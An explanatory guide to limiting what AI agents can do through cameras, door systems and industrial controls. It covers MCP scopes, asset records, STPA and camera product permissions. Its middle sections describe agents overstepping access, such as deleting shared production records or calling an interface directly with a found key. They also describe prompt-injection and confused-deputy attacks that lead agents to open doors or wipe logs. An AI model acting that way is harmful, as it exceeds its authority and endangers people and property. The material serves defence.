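# Access controls for AI agents connected to cameras, sensors and physical infrastructure

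## How AI agents connect to cameras, buildings and industrial equipment

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through connected tools. A tool is a single function the agent can call, such as "take a snapshot" or "set temperature". The mechanism that lets an agent search files or send email works just as well for anything else with a digital interface, which now includes many security cameras, thermostats, door locks and industrial pumps. Controlling an agent's access to these devices means deciding which tools it can call, on which devices, for whom and for how long, and enforcing those decisions.

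Engineers call the equipment at the other end of the connection operational technology (OT), which means programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world. The standard American reference is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers industrial control, building automation, transport and door-access systems. The guide has been under revision since NIST issued its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) in January. A system that only monitors can still count as OT because its purpose is usually to get somebody to act, as when a forced-door alarm brings a guard.

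AI agents commonly connect to devices through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides the tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main developer kits when the current version came out in July 2026. That figure covers tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how many agents can operate a door or a valve. Agents can also connect without MCP by calling a manufacturer's own interface directly or by using a web page as a person would.

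### One request, from the user to the motor

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent to check whether the loading door is open and, if it is, to close it. To check the door, the agent needs read access, which is permission to observe a system. To close it, the agent needs write access, which is permission to change the system's state.

The manager types into the host, the application that runs the conversation with the model. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. It opens a separate connector, called a client, for each MCP server, so the building's server cannot read the whole conversation or see into the server for the manager's calendar. Whoever runs the host sets the first permission by choosing which servers it can connect to.

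The client then asks the building's server for its list of tools. It can send a credential with the request, such as a password, key, certificate or token, to prove an identity to the server. The credential has a scope, the named set of actions and resources it permits. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so an agent with a status-only credential doesn't have to be shown a "close door" tool. The server must still refuse calls to tools outside those scopes, because a caller that already knows a tool's name can try to call it even if it isn't listed.

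The model picks "get door status" from the list and produces a structured request with the tool's name and the door's number. The host can send the request immediately or ask the manager first. In a March post on the labels that developers attach to tools, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggested that a host might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server and ask for confirmation before using destructive ones. This approach depends on whether the server can be trusted, because the server supplies the labels. The specification requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

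The result shows that the door is open, and the model then selects "close door". According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a person "should" always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how to ask for approval, so the host's developer decides whether the manager sees a confirmation box.

A company can place a gateway, a checkpoint that inspects traffic, between the host and the server. In the July version, each request stands alone and has the tool's name in its header, the outer part of the message, so a gateway can allow or refuse "close door" without opening the rest. The server's developer can also copy selected inputs into the header. If the header includes the door's number, the gateway could permit door 3 and block door 7. The standard allows only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values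 to be copied, so a temperature of 21.5 sent as a decimal number stays in the body, and a gateway that reads only headers will miss it.

The MCP server must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It can also hold a call and request more information, in which case the client asks the manager and resends the call with the reply. Once the call passes these checks, the server translates it into the door system's own commands. If the door system requires a login, the server uses its own credential for that system. If the server uses one account for all its callers, the door system receives the same identity for every call, and neither it nor any system after it can distinguish the manager's agent from anyone else's.

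The door's controller comes last and may apply its own rules. NIST describes the equivalent steps for a person with a badge. The reader passes the badge data to a door controller, an access server approves or refuses the request, and the control panel sends the unlock command only after approval. For the loading door, the controller switches on the motor, a sensor reports that the door has shut, and the result goes back to the model. A sensor that stops the motor when something is in the doorway also belongs at this end, where it works regardless of what anyone upstream permitted.

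All these checks have to happen at each call. Six national cyber security agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that a system which evaluates permissions only at start-up leaves a stale "allow" for an attacker to use. With physical equipment, the agent's readings can also become outdated, because some seconds pass between a reading and the agent's order. In that time, for example, a forklift may have driven into the doorway.

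### Controllers, operator screens and the Purdue model

A loading door needs little more than "open" and "close" commands, but much industrial equipment runs in a continuous control loop. A sensor measures a value such as the temperature of a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and an actuator such as a valve or heater corrects any difference. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly runs pumps, valves or machines. According to NIST, each cycle of the loop can take from milliseconds to minutes.

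An agent that changes a setpoint therefore stays outside the control loop. The controller keeps using the new setpoint after the agent has finished, even if that value is wrong.

A supervisory system collects readings from the controllers and sends them commands. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems do this for scattered sites such as pipelines and water networks. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send them new setpoints. Staff watch and adjust the process through an operator screen, called a human-machine interface. An agent with full use of that screen can see and change everything the operator can through it.

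The Purdue model sorts this equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. This version merges the top two levels.

| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
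|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
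| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and agents, often on data exported from below |

CISA places language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. A command from an agent at those levels to a pump has to pass down through the boundaries that engineers set up to keep problems on office networks from reaching machinery. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system persistent access to it. Such a design would work well for the first half of the manager's request, since the agent can read the door's status from a copy of the data. The second half requires write access, which this design doesn't provide, so someone would have to decide to build a separate path for it.

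Read access can also cause harm. Camera images show people, and CISA notes that even voltages, pressures and flow rates can reveal what an organisation is doing.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can get access to these systems in two ways. An organisation can give it its own identity, with a separate account, credential and set of permissions, or the agent can work inside a session that a user has already logged into, such as a building manager's browser window with the building's control page open.

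Borrowing the manager's session is attractive because it requires no setup. But unless its access is restricted, the agent can do everything the manager can, including things the manager has never done by hand, and the door system's log will attribute those actions to the manager. CISA wants logs to distinguish the AI's identity from any user's or machine's, which is possible if the agent has its own identity. A separate identity also allows least privilege, which means giving an agent only the resources, actions and time its task requires. However, it adds another secret to protect. ASD's ACSC points out that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them badly.

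Giving an agent a separate identity also introduces an old security problem called the "confused deputy", in which someone with fewer rights misuses a trusted agent. In one of several hypothetical cases the agencies describe, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

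Suppose a temporary warehouse worker's badge does not operate the loading door, but an AI agent's account does, and the worker asks the agent to open it. If the server checks only the agent's rights, the door opens, and the log shows an authorised action by an authorised agent. To refuse the request, the server would need information identifying the person who made it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists this problem, known as the confused deputy, as a security risk.

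Prompt injection can produce the same misuse even when the attacker has no account. It occurs when an agent reads text or other content as data but follows it as an instruction. The agencies mention instructions in a phishing email that reach an agent monitoring the inbox, and web searches that return hostile text. An agent that reads delivery notes before it operates the loading door is also exposed, because strangers write those notes. The borrowed session gives no protection, since an agent that follows an injected instruction acts with all of the manager's rights. Under either arrangement, the most harm an injected instruction can cause depends on what the agent's credentials permit and what the systems below it will accept.

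### Why physical systems differ from office software

An administrator can usually restore a lost file from a backup. Restoring a controller from a backup recovers its program and settings but does not undo a spoiled batch, a flooded room or a worker's injury. Many physical actions, such as dimming a light, are easy to reverse, but the commands for these can look much like the commands for irreversible actions, since both may consist of a tool name and a number.

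Operational technology (OT) also stays in use longer than office IT. NIST puts the life of office IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide to applying the rule that no user or device is trusted by default, describes life cycles of decades. Many of these devices predate modern access management, and operators may share one privileged account. Replacing or updating the equipment is slow because many processes run continuously and owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead.

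"Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption", according to CISA, so a controller on such a network cannot verify who sent a command. Some newer versions of industrial protocols include these protections, but owners often leave them off to simplify integration or to stay compatible with older equipment. Even if the host, the gateway and the MCP server all check permission correctly, anyone with a direct network connection to the controller can bypass all three. For people working remotely, CISA recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only entry point and requires the login that the old device cannot.

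Removing access can also be dangerous. Locking a suspicious office account does little harm, but isolating an OT system can disrupt a critical process and lead to a safety incident or a production shutdown. CISA therefore tells security teams to agree with operators on which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

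Revoking an agent's access therefore has to mean that nothing the agent holds, queued or created can still act. Cancelling its credential may leave a command waiting in a queue. It may also leave a standing rule, which is an automation the agent created that keeps running without it, such as "close the loading door at seven every evening". But some rules may be needed for safety. A rule that ventilates a cold store may be the only thing keeping the air breathable, and deleting it along with the agent's account could do more harm than the agent did.

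Engineers define a safe state for a process, which is the condition it should enter when control fails. Hazardous plants often have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and actuators, which forces the process into that state when readings cross fixed thresholds. NIST notes that these systems are often independent of ordinary control, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. The safe state varies with the place, so a fire exit should unlock when the power fails, while the gate around a machine that is still spinning should stay shut. CISA and its partners judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

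## Listing what an agent can reach and ranking its actions by physical consequence

Controlling an agent's access starts with listing what it can reach. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies explain how to do this for industrial systems in *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*. They call the result a definitive record, an accurate description of the system that staff update with every change. Compiling one takes time, so they advise starting with the systems whose failure would do the most damage, those that outside companies can reconfigure, and those with many connections to services whose security settings somebody else controls. A building system may meet all three criteria if a vendor's cloud agent can change its settings.

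The agencies' record covers equipment and connections. To cover agents as well, it needs an entry for each credential an agent can use.

| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Name and version | Building assistant, version 3 |
| Owner | A named person | The facilities manager |
| Host | The computer and application that run it | Server in the site office |
| Credential | Its name and scope, never the secret itself | Service account on the building system |
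| Tools | Every tool, by name | "Set temperature", "get door status" and so on |
| Devices reached | Everything the credential opens | Six air handlers, 40 thermostats, 12 doors |
| Read or write | For each device | Read on doors, write on thermostats |
| Expiry | The date access ends unless someone renews it | 31 March |
| Who can revoke | Someone reachable at any hour | Facilities manager, night security desk |

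An agent with three credentials gets three entries, because cancelling one credential leaves the other two working.

An agent's credential often permits more than its tools offer. A server may offer only "get temperature" while the account behind it can also change the setpoint. The entry should list everything the account permits, since one new tool would put the rest within the agent's reach. NCSC's *Secure connectivity for operational technology* lists questions for any new connection, including who the senior risk owner is and whether the connection will make the system depend on outside services. Whoever revokes the access can use the answer to the second question to see what may stop working.

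Staff can fill in the record by listing what each known agent holds and by exporting every account, key and token that the door system, the camera recorder and the building controllers accept. Any account that matches no known agent, person or machine needs an explanation. ASD's ACSC similarly recommends comparing a trusted registry of agents with the agents actually running.

Drawings and manuals help, but NCSC advises checking their age and asking engineers whether they match the current system. Passive monitoring, which watches network traffic without adding to it, can reveal connections missing from the drawings. Active scanning sends queries to devices and can freeze or crash old ones. The agencies therefore want the manufacturer to validate the method first, and suggest scanning during a planned maintenance window.

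The finished record would be valuable to an attacker, so agents shouldn't have general read access to it.

### Access that nobody approved

If an AI assistant on an engineer's laptop works through the engineer's open plant sessions, it will not show up in an export of accounts. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) calls this "shadow AI access". Cyolo is a security vendor, and a nearly identical article, *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, ran in the trade press. Neither version includes data or describes a real incident.

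In one of Cyolo's two hypothetical cases, an engineer asks an agent to make his laptop faster. The agent deletes large files that look unused, including production records on a shared drive that the engineer had open through a remote session. In the other case, a technician removes a security update on an agent's advice. Access controls on the agent would not prevent this, because the technician makes the change herself.

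Cyolo suggests asking what the device running the AI tool can already reach. Staff can start with the logs of the jump host and the remote-access portal, which show the laptops and accounts that open plant sessions. For each laptop, they then list the AI applications, browser extensions, MCP servers and any assistant built into approved office software. They also note shared drives and saved passwords. Asking the engineers directly is quicker and will turn up things a software list misses, provided nobody gets punished for answering.

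Once staff find an assistant, they can remove it or restrict it to a separate login that cannot open plant sessions. A laptop used only for plant work, with no assistant installed, is simpler to check. If the assistant does useful work on the plant's data, it should get its own entry, owner and credential.

Surveys suggest that undiscovered agents are common in office IT. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, is based on 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% of organisations had discovered a previously unknown agent, and 41% of respondents said this had happened more than once. Yet 68% said they had high confidence in their visibility of agents. The unknown agents were found most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model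 platforms (47%), so those are sensible places to look first.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had found "at least one AI agent or workflow" that security or IT hadn't known about. "Workflow" may include fairly simple automations. The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) press release says 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, although staff had already discovered the agents reported in the survey. The release gives no separate figure for plants or buildings. Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, funded the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

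Aembit commissioned another of the Alliance's surveys, *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* (2026), in which 68% could not clearly tell the two apart, which is the problem with a borrowed session. Zenity commissioned another, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which is a reason to record both what a credential permits and what the agent is supposed to do. All three sponsors are vendors with a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The percentages are weak evidence about factories, but they do show that an organisation should check its list even when it is confident in it.

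### Ranking by impact, likelihood and reversibility

The owner can use this list to rank the agent's possible actions. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but doesn't supply a scale.

Impact is the worst physical result the action could plausibly have, and it depends on the device as much as on the tool. A "set temperature" command might make people uncomfortable in an office, but it can ruin the stock in a vaccine fridge. The ranking therefore has to cover each combination of tool and device. To assess the device, NCSC suggests asking whether its failure would stop the business, harm people or equipment, or expose the rest of the system.

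Reversibility means how long it takes to restore the physical situation, which for the spoiled vaccine is never, however quickly someone corrects the setpoint.

Likelihood is the hardest factor to judge. It depends on how often the agent uses the tool, how often it makes mistakes, and whether strangers can write any of the text it reads. Multiplying likelihood by cost, a common way to score risk, can hide the actions that matter most. Suppose one action goes wrong once in 100 calls and costs £50 each time, while another goes wrong once in a million calls and costs £500,000. Both cost an average of 50p per call, but a small business can absorb only the first loss. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million failure rate for an agent whose model may change next month. It is safer to rank actions by impact and reversibility, and to use likelihood to decide which ones to deal with first.

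### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

A ranking covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. ASD's ACSC recommends finding others with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method widely used in aviation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss.

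The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". It lists four ways a control action can be unsafe, using an aircraft's automatic brakes as the example. The table gives that example alongside an invented one, an agent that runs the exhaust fan in an underground car park.

| How the action is unsafe | Aircraft brakes | Car-park fan |
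|---|---|---|
| Not given | Brakes stay off after landing | Fan stays off while fumes build up |
| Given wrongly | Brakes come on during take-off | Fan runs during a fire and draws smoke towards the exit |
| Given at the wrong time | Brakes come on too late after touchdown | Fan starts after people have walked into the fumes |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | Braking ends before the aircraft slows to taxi speed | Fan stops before the air is clear |

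A command that includes a number can also be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Leveson and Thomas count these errors under "given wrongly". The last row applies only to commands that continue over time. If the agent has separate "start fan" and "stop fan" tools, stopping too soon is a timing error in using "stop fan".

The analyst writes each unsafe action as a sentence with its context, such as "the agent stops the fan while carbon monoxide is above the limit". The context must be the true state of the car park, which engineers can check with a sensor whatever the agent believes. "The agent stops the fan because it believes the air is clear" describes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

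The "not given" row matters for permissions because denying the agent the fan tool is unsafe if nothing else starts the fan, much as deleting the cold store's ventilation rule would be. A conventional controller with a gas sensor should run the fan, and the agent should at most be able to ask for more air. The drawing of who controls what should show both the controller and the agent, because Leveson and Thomas warn that two controllers of one process may each make assumptions about what the other will do.

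STPA deliberately leaves out likelihood. An unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might fail. This makes the method slow and the list long, so STPA is best used to find dangers, and the ranking can then be used to decide where to focus effort.

### Harmless-looking reads and combined tools

Some reads deserve a high rank, and sorting tools into "read" and "write" and approving all the reads would miss them. Motion sensors, door counters and even carbon dioxide readings can show when a floor is empty. CISA singles out engineering data such as network diagrams, asset inventories and safety information, which stays valuable to an attacker. NCSC explains that physical equipment stays in service for so long that a leaked diagram remains accurate for years. A pressure reading goes out of date much faster, though CISA points out that training a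 model on such readings may preserve them for longer.

Several harmless pieces of information can also add up to a sensitive one, which NCSC calls data aggregation. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that the risk in agents comes less from single tool calls than from their combination. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. Without any attack or tool malfunction, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason when it notifies the colleague.

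A building agent could read an occupancy sensor and then email a contractor that the third floor is empty until Monday.

Checking every combination of tools by hand soon becomes impractical. Forty tools make 780 pairs, without counting longer sequences or the order of the calls. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling each tool by what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy, and writing rules about the labels. One rule can stop private data from flowing into any tool that sends information outside. Their rules can block a flow, allow it, require a person to confirm it, or require one action to follow another. The last type addresses STPA's "not given" category, for example by requiring the agent to restore normal ventilation after every temporary reduction.

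They tested the idea on a formal model of an agent, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The test covered a model rather than a running agent, and its result holds only if the labels are correct. ASD's ACSC suggests giving reading and acting to separate agents with strict boundaries between them, a cruder measure that needs no labels.

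### An illustrative example: a building agent with 40 tools

Suppose an office building's agent has 26 read-only tools, 10 that make easily reversible changes and 4 whose effects are hard to reverse. Another building owner could reasonably sort the tools differently.

| Kind of tool | Grant | Grant with limits | Require approval | Withhold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 18 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
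| Reversible write | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Hard to reverse | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 40 |

Eighteen of the reads return things like room temperatures and filter condition, and the owner grants them. Five show where people are. The agent needs some of this to avoid heating empty rooms, so it gets a count of people for each floor instead of each room. One read exports a person's door history and requires approval every time. The last two return the network diagram and the controllers' configuration files, which the agent doesn't need for heating or lighting. A rule that only separated reads from writes would have granted all 26.

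Among the reversible writes, the owner grants lobby lighting and maintenance tickets outright. Six others, including office temperature, fan speed and air dampers, come with limits. For instance, the agent can set offices only between 19 and 24 °C and has to wait between changes because constant switching wears out motors. The remaining two, turning off a floor's ventilation and setting the hot-water temperature, require approval. The hot-water setting is riskier than it looks because weeks of lukewarm water can allow Legionella bacteria to grow in the pipes.

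The hard-to-reverse tools are "unlock outside door", "cut power to a floor", "release fire-suppression gas" and "overwrite controller program". The first two have occasional legitimate uses, so a person must approve each call. The owner withholds the other two from the agent.

The owner then checks what the agent could do by combining tools. The agent could copy occupancy figures into the free-text box on maintenance tickets, which go to an outside contractor. The owner therefore replaces the box with a fixed list of faults and moves the ticket tool to "grant with limits", which changes the totals to 19, 12, 5 and 4. Fan speed and damper position also need a shared limit, because setting both to their lowest permitted values could leave a full meeting room short of fresh air.

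ASD's ACSC would probably consider this too permissive. It advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and on a strict reading the owner would withhold all five approval tools as well. That is a sensible way to start, since the owner can add a tool later when there is a record of how the agent behaves.

The ranking also goes out of date. If a clinic rents the third floor and plugs in a vaccine fridge, cutting power to that floor becomes more dangerous, even though nobody has changed the agent.

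## Setting permissions for cameras and recordings

An agent connected to a camera system mostly views live video, searches recordings and checks alerts, so whoever sets its permissions has to decide which footage it can see. Camera products differ widely in how much control over this they give the owner.

### Agent DVR's two connections

Agent DVR is recording software that people run on their own computers to manage their cameras. According to *Connect an AI Assistant*, the setup guide from the developer, iSpyConnect, every copy since version 8.0.3 includes an MCP server. An AI assistant can connect to this server through iSpyConnect's cloud service or directly over the owner's network, and the assistant's permissions depend on which connection it uses.

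With the cloud connection, the owner signs in and grants the assistant separate permissions for viewing, control and rules. Viewing covers live snapshots, recordings, the alert log and an hourly activity summary for each camera. Control covers changes such as arming the system or turning a camera. Rules let the assistant set up automations like "tell me if a red car turns up", which keep running after it disconnects. An owner who only wants to ask questions can grant viewing and leave the other two off.

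Once the owner clicks "Allow", the assistant can use every Agent DVR server on the account that has remote access switched on. The guide doesn't describe a way to limit access to particular cameras or times. To keep the assistant away from a nursery camera, the owner could run that camera on a second server with remote access off.

The local connection is on by default, and any device on the home Wi-Fi, including a visitor's laptop, can reach the cameras without a login unless the owner has enabled a setting called Protect API. With that setting on, the assistant must send an administrator's username and password, the most powerful login on the system. Enabling it is still the better choice because it shuts out the other devices. The guide describes the three separate permissions only for the cloud connection, and both connections offer the same tools, so a local assistant apparently gets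 viewing, control and rules together.

On either connection, the assistant cannot delete recordings, add or remove devices, restart the server or change its configuration, because the MCP server doesn't offer those commands. Leaving them out is a stronger protection than telling the model not to use them.

However, the control permission also covers disarming the system, disabling cameras and changing recording modes, so the owner can't let an assistant arm the system without also letting it disarm it. One of iSpyConnect's sample requests is "Disable all cameras in the home location." If an assistant does this just before a burglary, the effect is the same as deleting the footage. Switching the cameras back on takes seconds but doesn't recover the missing hours, so "disable camera" belongs with the hard-to-reverse actions.

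Control also affects other people's access, because it lets the assistant put cameras into groups, and Agent DVR uses those groups to decide which cameras a restricted user can see. If the assistant files the back-gate camera under "Outside", restricted users whose accounts don't include that group can no longer see it.

The owner can check what an assistant has done by reading the server's log. iSpyConnect's product overview, *Works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini*, says the server logs every request, but the setup guide says the owner has to set logging to "Debug" to see them. On the local connection, the log then shows each tool call and its inputs. On the cloud connection, the tools run on iSpyConnect's computers, and the owner's server records only the individual commands it receives.

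### What other vendors' connections provide

A camera product's "MCP server" may connect an agent to the camera system or only to its documentation. Avigilon's *Alta Video MCP connection* describes a server that answers questions about the documentation for Avigilon's camera system and cannot run reports or change settings. However, one of its sample prompts, "List all cameras and their online/offline status", sounds like a request for live data. Amazon's *Ring Appstore MCP Server*, for developers who build on Ring's home cameras, also serves only documentation. Rhombus, a cloud camera vendor, offers two servers, one for documentation and one that acts on the system. Before adding any of these to the access record, staff should ask the connected agent for the status of a real camera to check whether it returns live data.

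Spot AI sells cameras with video analysis. A server called *spot-ai-mcp*, which Spot AI neither built nor endorses, connects agents to them. The server can list cameras, count people, vehicles or forklifts over a period, produce number-plate reports and return live-view links for up to four cameras at a time, but it can't change anything. It also has a catch-all tool that fetches any documented page of Spot AI's interface, so an agent can read more than the other named tools cover.

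The server's key has whatever role the customer chose, and the instructions give "Owner" as an example. A narrower role would be safer, since an owner's key may allow actions that the server's tools do not.

Cisco's *Meraki MCP Server* describes a beta server for Meraki, Cisco's cloud-managed network equipment, that supports only read operations. Cisco still tells customers to give the agent a read-only key, because agents "are designed to be resourceful" and may call the Meraki interface directly if they can get at the key. Cisco's examples concern switches, Wi-Fi and internet links, but the advice applies to cameras too. It applies particularly to the administrator's password that a protected Agent DVR server requires, since that password may open functions that the assistant's tools leave out.

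Meraki also shows how a new connection can weaken an existing limit. A customer can restrict which internet addresses may call the Meraki interface, but Cisco's hosted server doesn't yet enforce the restriction, so somebody with a valid key can call from an address the customer meant to block. Customers who depend on the restriction can run Cisco's open-source version of the server themselves.

Intel's *MCP Server for VSS*, the most capable of these tools, connects agents to a sample application for searching and summarising video. An agent can search recordings and live cameras by text or image, follow a person or object live for 30 minutes by default, and add, pause or remove cameras. Removing a camera stops new footage but keeps the old. Intel's instructions explain how to connect an agent using a web address, but don't mention a login or permission levels. The installer mainly controls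 which tools are available by choosing which features to start. For example, a system without search doesn't have the search tools. That choice applies to every agent that connects. Anyone using the server with real cameras would need to put a login and a gateway in front of it.

Intel's *Release Notes* (September 2026) for a second video product describe an agent that can set up a new kind of monitoring from a conversation. Anyone who can talk to such an agent can start surveillance that no one had planned, so permission to set up monitoring should be separate from permission to ask about existing monitoring.

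### Choosing cameras, hours and detail

Suppose a warehouse has 60 cameras and keeps 30 days of recordings, or 60 × 30 × 24 = 43,200 camera-hours. A pallet goes missing from a loading bay overnight, and the manager asks an agent to find out when. The agent needs 12 hours of recordings from one camera, about 0.03% of the total.

The agent would get 720 camera-hours if the manager gave it either the right camera for the whole month or every camera for the right night. Limiting both the camera and the night would reduce this to 12.

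| Choice | What the missing pallet requires |
|---|---|
| Which cameras | The loading bay only |
| Live or recorded | Recorded |
| Which hours | 6 pm to 6 am on one night |
| Stills or video | Stills, then a short clip |
| Face search | No |
| Number-plate search | No, unless a vehicle took the pallet |
| Where the images may go | A model provider the company has approved |

Some products make several of these choices easy for human users. Verkada, a large cloud camera vendor, gives people access one site at a time. Its *Roles and Permissions for Cameras* includes a "Live-Only Viewer", who sees current pictures but no recordings, and an ordinary viewer, who sees both. The agent in the warehouse needs recordings but no live pictures. Verkada's *Custom Roles* lists live streams and historical footage as separate switches, so a person's account can be set up that way.

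Limiting an agent to certain hours of recording is harder, because neither Agent DVR's permissions nor Verkada's list of switches restricts which hours a user can see. The manager can get around this by exporting the 12-hour recording and giving the agent only that file. A company that gets such requests every week could build a small MCP server with one tool, which returns pictures from an approved camera for an approved period. That server would hold the powerful key, so it should run somewhere the agent can't read its files.

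An agent can often work from still images instead of video. For example, one picture a minute for 12 hours makes 720 images, which is enough to find the minute in which a pallet disappeared. The agent can then request a clip of that minute. Agent DVR already does something similar, sending the assistant a grid with one frame from each recording and then more frames from whichever recording looks relevant. A person can be as identifiable in a still as in a video, but a still shows less of what they were doing and has no sound.

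Verkada treats audio and streaming video as riskier than other camera data. Programs connect to its system with credentials called API keys. According to Verkada's *Quick Start Guide*, an administrator can choose read-only or read-and-write access for each product line and set separate permissions for "critical endpoints" such as streaming video and camera audio. An administrator can therefore give an agent a key that fetches still images but can't open a live stream.

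### Face and number-plate search

Camera-hours are a poor measure once an agent can search for a particular person. Suppose the warehouse agent searches all 60 cameras for one worker's face and gets back 40 stills from the past month. Those stills could show when she arrives, whom she has lunch with and how often she visits the first-aid room, even though there are far fewer of them than the 720 images from the loading bay. The permission should therefore reflect how much footage the agent can search, even if it receives few pictures.

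Face search and plate search should each require a separate permission, whatever else data-protection law requires. Verkada's roles for human users come close to this, with separate switches for AI-powered search, people analytics, number-plate analytics and lists of "persons of interest", the faces a customer has asked the system to recognise.

API keys offer less precise control than the permissions for human users. According to Verkada's list of functions, a key with read access can fetch every number plate that a camera has seen, with images and times, and the list of persons of interest, with the time each was last seen. Enrolling a new face requires write access. A read-only camera key thus appears to give an agent plate sightings that a human user would need a separate permission to view. An administrator who wants to withhold those sightings can put a gateway between the agent and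 Verkada that allows only the functions the agent needs.

In Agent DVR, face and plate recognition are settings on each camera, and an assistant with control can switch them on. An owner who has left face recognition off for privacy should therefore also withhold control from the assistant. In Intel's search server, an agent can start a search with just a picture and then keep watching for the same person. The operator can prevent this by leaving search off, but then the agent can't search for objects such as pallets either.

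### Where the images go

Limits on what an agent can fetch don't cover what happens to a picture afterwards. iSpyConnect stores no frames that pass through its cloud connection, but it notes that the assistant's provider handles them under its own policy. If the assistant runs its model in the cloud, pictures go there even when it uses the local connection. The company's overview says this connection "never leaves your network", but that applies only to the link between the assistant and the recorder. The warehouse may delete its recordings after 30 days while copies remain in a chat history.

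Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, gives camera owners more choice over cameras than Agent DVR does. When owners connect an outside app, they pick the individual devices to share on a permissions screen. Amazon's *High Level App Deployment Architecture* explains that the app's access tokens cover only the devices and operations the user authorised. Owners can stop sharing at any time, with immediate effect, but Ring warns that the developer may keep and use data it has already received.

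Amazon's content policy bans apps for stalking people or for building profiles of their movements across several customers' properties. It also requires apps to give customers easy access to monitoring activity or logs. The policy gives Amazon grounds to remove an app, but the app may already have collected pictures by then.

Encryption can prevent outside apps from collecting readable video. In September 2026, Amazon's *Ring Appstore API Release Notes* announced two modes that do this. With end-to-end encryption, a camera doesn't appear to outside apps. With "Throw Away the Key", an app can still find the camera, but during the initial rollout it receives only encrypted video that it can't read. Either mode suits a bedroom camera if the owner doesn't want an outside agent's help with it.

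### The Verkada breach of 2021

Verkada's customers include schools, hospitals and police departments. In 2021 its support staff could open customers' cameras remotely to fix problems such as a picture that was too dark. On 8 March, an intruder got into a misconfigured support server, found credentials for an account with "Super Admin" rights and used them to log in to the support tools. Fortune (2021) quoted the security researcher Elisa Costante, who was worried that the hack was unsophisticated and simply used valid credentials.

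The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), filed after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleges that this access let the intruder view more than 150,000 live cameras. The intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, young children playing and prisoners in their cells, and viewed some cameras for 90 minutes or more. The intruder also used Verkada's people-search feature, which could match faces and filter images by gender or clothing colour.

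Verkada's *Summary* of its own investigation gives smaller figures. The intruder used the support tools to get into the accounts of 68 customers, with at most 4,530 cameras between them, including cameras seen only as thumbnails. The support server exposed image files from another 29 customers. The intruder ran 15 searches for people in five organisations.

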